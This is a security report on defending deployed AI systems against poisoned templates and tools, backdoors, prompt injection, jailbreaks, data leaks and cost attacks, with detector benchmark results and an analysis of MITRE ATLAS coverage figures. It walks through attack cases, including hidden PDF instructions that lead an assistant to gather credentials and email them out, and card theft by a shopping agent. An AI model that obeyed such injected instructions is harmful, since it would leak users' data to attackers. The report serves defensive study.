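Fogel and colleagues call templates an undefended attack surface. They have good evidence that the scans and prompt defences they tried leave templates undefended, although some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, a security company. Other runtime controls might do better. For example, a filter placed after the template could check the finished prompt, including the hidden instruction.

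A check on tool calls might also have caught an attack on a shopping agent. When a checkout form appeared, the agent ran a line of code that sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server. It then completed the purchase normally, so the customer saw nothing unusual. But the tool call and the network request both contained the address of a server unrelated to the shop.

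The simplest check before deployment is to compare the template with the developer's official version, which would expose the added lines. But companies often customise their templates, so it would also flag many harmless changes. A company could reduce these false alarms by comparing each file with the last version it reviewed and approved.

A more specific scanner could look for templates that search users' messages for a fixed phrase and then insert an instruction. Fogel and colleagues say such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but an attacker could get around it by encoding the phrase or splitting up the code.

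### Poisoned agent tools

Agents often rely on tools written by strangers and published in online registries. MITRE records three ways to poison a tool, and each leaves different evidence.

*Definition and Instructions.* The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which tells the agent how to use the tool. Connecting the tool can be enough to activate them, because the agent reads the descriptions of all its tools together. This also means one tool's description can change how the agent uses another. A reviewer may miss the instructions if the interface shows only part of the description, so a check has to cover the full text the model receives.

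*Implementation.* The attacker changes the tool's program. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the message as requested but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. The agent acts correctly, and a check on its tool call shows only the correct address because the tool adds the attacker's address later. The outgoing mail log may show the extra recipient, and a review of the tool's code would. If the tool runs on its maker's server, the customer may not have access to the log or the code.

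In a runtime response attack, a tool returns text designed to influence what the agent does next. The text passes through the running system, so a check on tool results can examine it like other untrusted text.

MITRE grades the altered program as Realized, the altered description as Demonstrated and the malicious response as only Feasible. The altered program has the strongest evidence, and it is also the form that filters on prompts and tool calls are least able to detect.

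Approving a tool once isn't enough, because an attacker can publish a harmless tool, wait for people to adopt it, and then release a malicious update. MITRE calls this a rug pull. If a company already uses the tool, the attack is planted after its agent has been deployed. Fixing the version and reviewing each update helps with tools the company installs, but the maker of a remotely hosted tool can change it without the company installing anything. Removing a malicious tool from the registry does not remove copies that are already installed.

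### Why plausible wrong answers get past output filters

An output filter can stop some effects of a backdoor that nobody has detected. If a trigger makes a model give instructions for making a weapon, a filter for dangerous content can block the answer just as it would after a jailbreak. If the trigger makes the model produce gibberish instead, that is also easy to recognise.

A wrong answer written in normal prose has no such feature. Fogel and colleagues asked a model what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for his son. The correct answer was the priesthood, but the triggered model answered that he wanted Tesla to become a doctor. That sentence contains nothing forbidden, so a filter would need the right answer to flag it. A check against a trusted source could catch the error if the source covers the question, which is more likely for an assistant that answers from company documents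 than for a general chatbot.

Monitoring average accuracy may not reveal these attacks. Suppose one question in a thousand contains the trigger and accuracy on those questions falls from 90% to 15%. Overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little for most companies to notice.

### Detecting the effect and identifying the cause

When a filter blocks a forbidden answer, it doesn't identify the cause, which might be a jailbreak, an injected instruction in a retrieved document, a backdoor, or a flaw in the model that nobody planted. The right response depends on the cause. If a company mistakes a backdoor for a jailbreak, it may suspend the account of a user who may have typed the trigger innocently, and the backdoor will remain in place for other users to trigger.

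Finding the cause takes further tests. Investigators can look for a phrase that the flagged prompts share, remove it, and see whether the behaviour stops. They can then repeat the original prompts with a trusted copy of the model or the official template. The template experiments used this design, testing clean and altered templates with and without the phrase. If the answers go wrong only when the altered template and the phrase are both present, the template is the likely cause. These tests require the full prompts, so a log that contains only "blocked: harmful content" would leave investigators with little to test.

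A vendor whose filter blocks the output of some backdoored models can fairly claim to reduce the harm. But it should not list Poison AI Model as a technique it detects unless its product can distinguish a poisoned model from other possible causes of that output.

### Controls for building and for operation

MITRE's life-cycle tags show when an organisation should apply each of the main measures.

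| Mitigation | While building | While operating |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation | None |
| Verify AI Artifacts (checksums) | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation; AI Model Engineering | None |
| Vulnerability Scanning | Data Preparation; AI Model Engineering | None |
| Sanitize Training Data | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation | Monitoring and Maintenance |
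| Validate AI Model (includes tests for triggers) | AI Model Evaluation | Monitoring and Maintenance |
| Code Signing | None | Deployment |
| Generative AI Guardrails | AI Model Engineering; AI Model Evaluation | Deployment; Monitoring and Maintenance |
| AI Telemetry Logging | None | Deployment; Monitoring and Maintenance |

A product that only filters live traffic provides none of the first three measures. If the vendor also sells those measures, the buyer should ask which product provides each one. Some models keep learning from new data after deployment, so the cleaning of training data continues during operation. MITRE also recommends monitoring models in use for drift that may indicate tampering.

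Some of the tags are too narrow. Checksums and vulnerability scans are not tagged for the operating phase, yet an intruder can replace a model file after launch, and an attacker can change a tool after it has passed its scan (a rug pull). A company therefore needs to repeat the building-stage checks whenever a model, template or tool changes, and have the system refuse any version that has not passed them.

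## Attacks on the running system

An attack on an AI system in use usually passes through something that a runtime defence reads. However, it may look too much like ordinary use to be detected, or do its damage before the defence can act. Runtime defences are best suited to detecting prompt injection, jailbreaks, misuse of an agent's tools, data leaks and resource exhaustion. Even for these, a detector that does well in one test can fail almost completely in another.

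### One injection from document to theft

In Crone's example of indirect injection, an employee uploads a PDF from an outside supplier to a workspace where Claude has tools connected to the company's internal systems. The PDF contains an instruction, in tiny white letters, to search for anything containing credentials and summarise what it finds. To complete the attack, suppose the PDF also contains an instruction to email the summary to an outside address.

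| Step | A filter could | A permission check could | A log could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude receives the PDF's text | Find the hidden instruction and remove it | Refuse files from unapproved sources | The file, its source and who uploaded it |
| Claude reads the instruction | Do little, unless it has access to the model's activations | Do nothing, as there is no action to check | The full prompt |
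| Claude proposes a search for credentials | Notice that the search does not fit the employee's request | Refuse access to the folders that hold credentials | The search terms and results |
| Claude proposes an email | Find passwords in the message | Refuse the outside address, or ask the employee to confirm | The recipient and the message |

The evidence of an attack gets stronger at each step, but there is less time to stop it. When the PDF arrives, a filter has only an odd sentence to judge, and this is weak evidence because supplier manuals are full of instructions. By the third step, the evidence is stronger because the assistant is searching for passwords when the employee asked for a summary of prices.

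Expel's detection looks for instruction-like text that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, although Crone gives no error rates. Expel works from records, so its alert comes after the tool call. In Crone's version, the attack ends with the summary, and the passwords are still in the company's workspace when the alert arrives. In the longer version, only an inline control could reliably stop the email.

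### Why permission checks can stop unrecognised attacks

A permission check determines whether an agent may take a particular action, with particular data, for a particular user, regardless of the reason for the action. If the assistant has no right to open the folder with the credentials, its search of that folder fails, whether the search resulted from a hidden instruction, a careless employee or a mistake by the model. An attacker who rewords the instruction to get past a filter still can't get past the permission check, because the check doesn't depend on the instruction's wording.

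MITRE recommends setting permissions in three places. An agent that serves many users should have only the access its tasks require, since otherwise a junior employee could use it to obtain documents meant for directors. An agent that acts for one user should have no permissions that the user lacks. A tool that several agents share should run with the calling agent's permissions. If it used its own administrator key, agents could use it to exceed their own permissions.

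A system can also avoid having to recognise injections by keeping untrusted text away from the part that plans actions. Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that the weaknesses of detectors do not affect such designs. A sentence in the PDF cannot add an email to a plan if the planner never reads the PDF, though it might still distort the summary the employee receives.

Permission checks cannot distinguish good uses of a permitted action from bad ones. An assistant in an accounts department has to email outsiders, so a rule against outside addresses would stop it from doing its job. The company could allow only known customers and suppliers, but the attacker in Crone's example might be a supplier. Detection is most useful for actions that the company cannot forbid, such as sending these emails.

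The check also has to cover every way the agent can trigger an action. MITRE notes that an agent can sometimes make an installed application act by opening a special link, which may bypass the usual confirmation request. Attackers can also undermine human approval by flooding reviewers with trivial requests, so MITRE suggests matching the amount of review to an action's possible consequences.

### Leaks of sensitive data

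Data can leave a system without any tool call. MITRE describes an attack in which the model's answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. The user's chat program loads the image automatically, and the request sends the data to the attacker's server. A permission check on the email tool would not stop this. An output filter could look for links to unfamiliar servers. The chat program could also refuse to load images from those servers, which works even if nobody notices that the address contains private data.

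More often, the output filter has to recognise the sensitive data itself. Card numbers and access keys have regular formats, so fixed rules can find many of them. Names and addresses are harder to find and usually need a classifier. A paraphrased plan to buy a competitor has no fixed format, and a filter would need information that the plan is secret. The filter can prevent a leak if it holds back the answer until it has checked the whole text. If the system displays each word as the model produces it, the user may already have read part of the secret by the time the filter reacts.

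According to MITRE, leaked information can come from the model's training data, the sources connected to the model, or other users' information. For connected sources, the company can retrieve only documents that the current user is allowed to open, which leaves little for an output filter to catch. It can also keep users' sessions separate. Neither measure protects secrets in the training data, because the model's weights contain them regardless of who is asking.

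Logs can show afterwards which customers' data leaked. But a log of full prompts and answers also contains the secrets, so it needs protection too.

### How well detectors recognise injected instructions

Liu tested fifteen publicly released detectors on the text that tools return to an agent. Each detector scores the text before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task. Most are small models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so they need little compute to run.

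Two of the test sets came from simulated environments. AgentDojo has tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an attacker or a language model, so all the outputs were harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. This produced 432 injected outputs for AgentDojo and 584 for τ-bench. A third test set, BIPIA, supplied 2,435 texts with attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

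The table gives results for six of the detectors. For the figures on attacks caught, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. The last two columns use the detectors' default thresholds.

| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench |
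|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and almost useless on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data. They came from the same generator as the test attacks and had the same form, but did not include the test attacks themselves. Horizon-Labs, which led both agent tests, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu found no overlap between the test attacks and the parts of its training data that contain such instructions.

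Liu concludes that a detector works on texts whose form resembles its training data, and that having the wording of an attack in that data helps much less. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs that contained the other nine. The conclusion is plausible, but only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published training data to check it.

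False alarms were more consistent between the two agent environments, but tests on ordinary prose did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

False positives build up over a task because a task has several outputs and one flag is enough to stop it. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. If errors were independent, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would stop about 18% of harmless tasks for an agent that reads 20 tool outputs per task.

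Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At the same 1% false positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent tests. That is less than the best small detectors caught, and each check requires running a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

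The detectors rely heavily on text that looks like a command. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for agents that browse the web, found that the detectors usually caught attacks with explicit instructions but missed attacks that had none or hid them among other text. In Liu's tests on BIPIA, most detectors also missed instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. Missing those matters less than missing an instruction to transfer money, which is a reason to look at results by type of attack.

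#### Direct injection and harmless prompts about security

A detector for direct injection reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on user prompts, including 1,472 harmless ones that resemble attacks because they discuss security, system prompts or instructions.

Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. The same detector flagged 31.4% of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Raising the threshold would not have solved this, because the detector gave many of these prompts scores as high as those of real attacks. In one run, 32.1% of all the harmless security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more out of 1.

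Among detectors that Shire and Kim did not train, ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.6% of the harmless security-related prompts. DeBERTa-PI caught more attacks (94.4%) but flagged 80.4% of the harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of the harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these false positive rates do not apply to average traffic. However, a security team's assistant might receive such prompts all day.

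Across this study and Liu's, ProtectAI v2 did far better than Prompt Guard 2 at catching attacks in users' prompts but far worse at catching them in tool outputs. The two studies used different thresholds, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A company whose assistant reads both kinds of text should test detectors on each, and may need a different detector for each.

### Jailbreaks and Anthropic's classifiers

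A jailbreak defence can check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. Checking the answer helps because the defence can detect forbidden content even when the jailbreak that produced it is unfamiliar.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists permitted content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples from this list, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates after every token of the answer how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system stops generating the answer.

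The defence can therefore act before the user has the whole answer, but only if the software around it works. A bug in an early test version let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

In an automated test with new jailbreaks seeking chemical weapons information, Claude refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

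*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Constitutional Classifiers. Some harmful answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so the new classifier reads the whole exchange. This took more compute, which Anthropic reduced by adding a lighter check in front of the classifier.

That check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations as it produces each token. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It averages its score over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not set it off. If the average is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier and combines the two scores:

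final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. A false alarm from the probe alone usually uses some extra computation but doesn't annoy a customer, so Anthropic can make the probe sensitive.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. In the table, a high-risk weakness is one that let a single attack get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The older system in the table is a later implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the figure Sharma and colleagues reported.

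| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | High-risk weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in about 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in about 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in about 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
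| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in about 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute. The 3.5% figure is relative to the older classifiers, so the system's compute is an even smaller share of what the model itself uses. The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is much weaker. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate found for the classifier that reads the whole exchange, they would have found only one or two.

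Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions on a subject. After much effort, specialists outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe. These are Anthropic's tests of its own product.

Anthropic's low refusal rates do not show that another vendor could detect prompt injection equally well. Instructions for making a nerve agent have unusual content and few customers ask for them, but an injected instruction can read like ordinary business text, as in the Copilot attack.

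### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the other requests.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

A vendor could advertise this detector as 99% accurate, even though only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about one in 106, are real. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 841 hours to review them all. If the detector instead blocks every request it flags, it blocks 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests.

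Improving the true positive rate to 100% would add only five true alarms. Reducing the false positive rate would help far more. At 0.05%, the service would have about 500 false alarms, and 16% of all alarms would be real. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That figure includes any true attacks it flagged, so its false positive rate on that traffic was no higher than 0.05%. The trial does not show what share of the attacks in that traffic the system caught.

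Combining detectors can increase or reduce false alarms. If a company raises an alarm when either of two detectors flags a request, it catches more attacks but also gets the false alarms of both. In *WAInjectBench*, the false positive rate of a combination was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors wrongly flagged different texts.

For the same reason, requiring two detectors to agree can remove many false alarms. Two independent detectors like the one above would both flag about 90 of the 100 attacks, along with about 100 harmless requests. Nearly half of the alarms would then be real, but the pair would miss about five more attacks than a single detector. Expel requires both suspicious text and an unrelated tool call, which should help in a similar way, but the two signals may not be independent.

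### Repeated attempts

A detector that blocks 95% of attempts may still fail against one persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a detector blocks 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 51.2% chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts and about a 99% chance in 90. Even with a detector that blocks 99% of attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance after 69.

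Real attempts are rarely independent. A detector with fixed rules gives the same result for the same prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by resending one that was blocked. The 95% may also be an average over different kinds of attack. A detector might always block 19 kinds and always miss the twentieth, so an attacker who happened to choose the twentieth would succeed every time.

The attacker may also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than the attacks in fixed test sets, so Liu describes the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds.

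Defenders can also respond between attempts. If a service suspends an account after three blocked requests, the attacker needs more accounts to reach the fourteenth attempt. A 95% block rate therefore gives more protection when each block also raises an alert. An indirect injection can be harder to limit this way, because the attacker can plant the same instruction in many documents and wait for different users to open them.

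### Resource exhaustion

Some attackers send requests to slow a service down or run up its owner's bill. Query limits and caps on each job's tokens, running time, tool calls and cost can stop further work as soon as a total reaches its limit. Enforcing these limits requires only counting, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is malicious.

MITRE distinguishes three forms of Cost Harvesting. In Excessive Queries, the attacker sends many ordinary requests, and a limit on the number of requests helps. In Resource-Intensive Queries, the attacker sends fewer requests, but each takes a lot of computation, for example because it demands an extremely long answer. Counting requests may miss these, so the caps on tokens and running time matter more. In Agentic Resource Consumption, an injected instruction makes an agent call tools needlessly or keep delegating work to itself. The attacker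 may send only one document, and the victim's own agent then generates the traffic.

A spending limit, like a permission check, limits the damage without identifying an attack. A limit of $2 per job stops an endless loop once it has cost $2, whether an attacker or a programming error caused it. If all customers share one budget, an attacker can shut out everyone else by using it up, but separate budgets avoid this.

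Harmless surges in use can look the same as attacks. A popular product launch may bring thousands of requests in an hour, and a legitimate research task may need hundreds of tool calls. The company can still decide how much it is willing to spend before it knows whether a surge is an attack. MITRE grades Cost Harvesting and all three of its forms as only Feasible, so there is less evidence of such attacks on deployed systems than there is for prompt injection.

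### Attacks that look like normal use

An attacker with a stolen password or access key can use an AI system much as the account's owner does. MITRE lists this technique as Valid Accounts and grades it as Realized. The system logs every request, but each one comes from an account authorised to make it. Permission checks limit what the attacker can reach, but they allow everything the account's owner may do.

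Detection depends on the attacker behaving differently from the account's owner, for example by logging in from another country or suddenly asking about payroll files. Login records may show the first, but detecting the second requires records of prompts or tool use. The difference may be small if the attacker works slowly and asks ordinary questions, and there may be none if the attacker is an employee using their own account. New staff and people who change jobs also behave in ways the detector hasn't seen from them before, so a sensitive detector will flag them too.

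False information in a company's documents can be equally hard to recognise. MITRE's definition of RAG Poisoning includes documents that mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Suppose someone changes a supplier's bank account number in a document that the assistant consults. The assistant repeats the false number and cites the document. An injection detector finds no instructions to flag, and an output check that compares the answer with the document finds a match. To detect the change, the company would need to compare the number with a separate trusted record or notice who edited the document.

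Other attacks cause harm outside the system. MITRE's External Harms covers attackers who use a victim's system to harm its owner, its users or the public, for example by causing financial loss or damaging a reputation. A fraudster might use a company's assistant to write letters asking pensioners to confirm their bank details. The company's logs contain the requests and the letters, but these may look like a bank's normal correspondence. The theft happens later, in accounts the company cannot see. The company may learn of the fraud only when a victim or the police contact it, and can then search its logs for the letters.

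## What a coverage percentage means

A coverage percentage is a fraction:

coverage = catalogue entries that the defence addresses ÷ catalogue entries counted

To calculate a coverage percentage, a vendor has to choose which unit to count (tactics, techniques or sub-techniques), which entries to leave out, what kind of response counts as addressing an attack, and which edition of the catalogue to use. Two vendors with identical products could choose differently and publish very different figures, both calculated correctly.

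### One mitigation, six percentages

Generative AI Guardrails is the ATLAS mitigation closest to a product that filters prompts and answers. In the July 2026 file, MITRE links it to 23 entries (18 techniques and 5 sub-techniques). Those links give six different coverage figures, depending on the unit counted.

| Unit | Reached | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics with at least one linked technique or sub-technique | 12 | 16 | 75% |
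| Tactics with at least one linked technique | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| Techniques with their own link | 18 | 101 | 18% |
| Techniques with their own link or a linked sub-technique | 20 | 101 | 20% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques with their own link | 23 | 178 | 13% |
| The same, if sub-techniques inherit their parent's link | 32 | 178 | 18% |

The share of tactics is so much higher because a single link is enough for a tactic to count as covered. Impact contains 19 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE links guardrails to only one of them, a sub-technique. Without that link, the count would be 11 tactics instead of 12. The four tactics without any link are Reconnaissance, AI Model Access, Credential Access and Collection.

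The last row depends on whether a link to a technique also covers its sub-techniques, and MITRE's links don't make this clear. MITRE links guardrails to prompt injection as a whole but to none of its three forms, while it links telemetry logging to prompt injection and to each of the three forms.

Inheritance is reasonable for prompt injection, since guardrails can screen both users' prompts and retrieved text. It is much less reasonable for supply chain compromise, which accounts for the other six inherited entries. MITRE links guardrails to this technique because they can detect harmful code in a model's output. But the forms of supply chain compromise include tampered datasets, models and agent tools, and a filter that reads a chatbot's answers cannot inspect a dataset. If only the forms of prompt injection inherit the link, guardrails cover 26 entries, or 15%.

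### What a link promises

All six figures count links to a mitigation, so none measures detection. MITRE gives a short reason for each link. Only four of the 23 reasons for guardrails mention detecting anything, and most of the others mention blocking, filtering, rejecting or preventing. None of the 23 includes a success rate. The PIGuard detector caught 95.1% of injected instructions in one test and 2.1% in another, but its link to prompt injection would be the same in both cases.

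Some links also concern a later step than the one the technique describes. In Retrieval Content Crafting, an attacker writes a document for an AI assistant to retrieve. MITRE links guardrails to this technique because they can reject such content at retrieval, which may be weeks after the attacker wrote it. Another link concerns attackers who obtain a generative AI service to use in their attacks. The service's provider runs the guardrails that could stop them, so a filter at the target company does not help.

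Only these two links connect guardrails to Resource Development, one of the tactics that Expel says no security team can detect. A vendor that counts MITRE's links could therefore claim coverage of that tactic while Expel claims none, even if both companies' products recognised the same attacks.

The choice of mitigations can change the coverage percentage as much as the choice of unit. The next table starts with guardrails and adds three other ATLAS mitigations, one at a time. Each row gives the combined total so far.

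| Mitigation added | Main response | Tactics reached | Techniques with their own link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Guardrails | Block | 12 (75%) | 18 (18%) |
| AI Telemetry Logging | Log | 14 (88%) | 25 (25%) |
| Publishing less technical information | Hinder | 15 (94%) | 34 (34%) |
| Restricting the permissions of privileged agents | Hinder | 16 (100%) | 35 (35%) |

Logging adds two tactics to the coverage count, AI Model Access and Collection, even if nobody reads the logs. Publishing less adds Reconnaissance because it may leave an attacker with less to find. The permissions cover only one more technique, stealing passwords from the documents an assistant can retrieve, but that is enough to add Credential Access, the last uncovered tactic.

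A company with these four measures could truthfully say that it addresses every tactic in ATLAS. But 66 of the 101 techniques would have no direct link to any of the four, and the company might not receive an alert about any of the other 35.

### How much three excluded tactics contain

The choice of unit also affects how large an exclusion looks. The three tactics Expel leaves uncovered (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging) make up 19% of the tactics in ATLAS, but they contain 24 of the 101 techniques (24%) and 56 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques (31%). Tactics vary in size, with 26 techniques and sub-techniques in Resource Development and seven in Credential Access.

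It isn't entirely clear whether the exclusion includes Manipulate AI Model and its four sub-techniques. MITRE lists them under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence, and Expel claims to cover Persistence. If those five entries aren't excluded, the number of excluded entries falls to 51 (29%).

Expel's 13 tactics are 81% of the total, but Crone doesn't say how many techniques Expel covers. The 13 tactics contain 78 techniques, and because some techniques belong to three tactics, as few as nine could be enough to reach all 13. Expel's claim could therefore mean that it covers anywhere from 9% to 77% of the techniques in ATLAS. If Expel counts each technique under only one tactic, the minimum rises to 13 techniques.

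Expel's labelling makes a technique count harder to predict. Its rule is one primary technique per detection, but in Crone's example of the PDF with hidden instructions, the detection gets two labels in sequence, one for prompt injection and one for tool misuse. Both labels are sensible, but a vendor that counts both can report twice as many techniques from the same alert as a vendor that counts only the primary one.

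### How a new edition changes the figure

A product's coverage percentage can fall because ATLAS has added techniques, even if the product hasn't changed. Suppose a product covered 33 of the 66 techniques in the September 2025 edition, or 50%. By July 2026 ATLAS had 101 techniques, so the same 33 would be 33%. The new techniques may describe attacks that were already possible in 2025.

A new edition can also increase the number of tactics a vendor covers. The September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, and MITRE added a sixteenth, Lateral Movement, that October. It listed AI Agent Tool Invocation, a technique already in the catalogue, under the new tactic. A vendor that already covered this technique could therefore count Lateral Movement as covered without writing a new rule. Crone says Expel's coverage "expands as the framework itself expands", which may mean that Expel adds new detections or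 only that it relabels old ones.

ATT&CK has the same problem, though it changes less often. MITRE's *Version History* lists new editions every April and October since late 2023, so any percentage based on ATT&CK is likely to refer to an old edition within about six months.

The April 2026 edition, version 19, split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics in the Enterprise matrix from 14 to 15. SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* explains that Stealth covers techniques for staying unnoticed while security tools run normally, and Defense Impairment covers techniques for breaking those tools. The matrix now has 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques.

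Suppose two products each covered 12 of the 14 old tactics (86%), including Defense Evasion. For that tactic, the first product only has rules that look for hidden files, so it now covers 12 of 15 tactics (80%). The second also has a rule for attackers who switch off a firewall, so it covers 13 of 15 (87%). The old figure was the same for both products, so the split gives buyers useful information in this case.

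An identifier can also stay in use after its meaning changes. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that Stealth took over the identifier TA0005 from Defense Evasion. A dashboard that searches for TA0005 still finds results, but they cover a narrower set of behaviours. Elastic's software flags the affected rules so that customers can relabel them, as its *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes. Until a customer relabels them, its coverage map mixes two editions of ATT&CK.

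### What researchers found in endpoint products

The best evidence on coverage claims comes from the use of ATT&CK in ordinary security software. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines products that look for attacks on laptops and servers. These products use rules that each describe a suspicious event, such as somebody using a Windows program to erase the computer's logs. Vendors label their rules with ATT&CK techniques, usually by hand.

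The researchers collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and compared the rules' labels with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics and 191 techniques. They did not count sub-techniques, because vendors did not commonly label them.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Tactics covered | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Techniques covered | 55% | 52% | 48% |
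| Tactics covered by high-risk rules | No risk scores | 13 | 12 |
| Techniques covered by high-risk rules | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

All three products cover nearly every tactic in the catalogue but only about half of the techniques. The last two rows count only rules that the vendor scored as high or critical risk. Rules with low scores often produce false alarms or concern minor events, so analysts are less likely to investigate their alerts. Without the lower-scoring rules, the share of techniques covered falls by about half at Splunk and Elastic, but each product loses only one tactic.

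A technique counts as covered whether a product has one rule for it or a hundred. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted Windows programs. In each product, 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule.

Virkud and colleagues also examined Sigma, a public collection of 2,195 labelled rules from many contributors. Its rules covered 79% of techniques, far more than any of the commercial products. The researchers reported Sigma separately because its rules may not all go through the same quality checks, which a buyer ranking all four by coverage would overlook.

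#### The techniques without rules

The three commercial products had no rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and agreed on likely reasons, sometimes more than one per technique. For 21 of them, the available detection methods were ineffective, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Another 13 techniques target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and 8 take place on third parties' platforms.

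Detecting nine more techniques depends on which applications the customer uses, so the customer may have to write the rules. A customer with enough staff can close that gap. The researchers found no explanation for the lack of coverage for two of the techniques. In one of these, attackers look through a victim's browser data, which the researchers thought the computer's own logs should show.

Together, the three products covered 138 techniques (72%). A company with only Carbon Black would raise its coverage from 55% to 72% by buying the other two, but it might gain little protection if the additional rules produce many false alarms or cover attacks it is unlikely to face.

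#### Different labels for the same attack

Virkud and colleagues then checked whether vendors agree on what their rules cover. They found 37 threats (malware, hacking groups, campaigns or software flaws) that were mentioned in the rules of at least two products. The products agreed on only 37 of 296 technique labels (12.5%). For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a label, and for only one threat did the labels match completely.

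Some of this disagreement is expected, because a hacking group does many things and each vendor may look for a different one. But the researchers also found that products label the same event differently. One Windows command associated with the attack tool Meterpreter would trigger a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it as manipulating access tokens, while Splunk labels it as using a command interpreter and as creating or modifying a system process. All these labels are defensible because the attacker uses the command interpreter to gain another user's access.

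In another case, Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for unusual uses of a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files its rule under Command and Control, while Splunk uses Exfiltration. If neither company had other rules for those tactics, their coverage maps would show different gaps even though the products catch nearly the same events.

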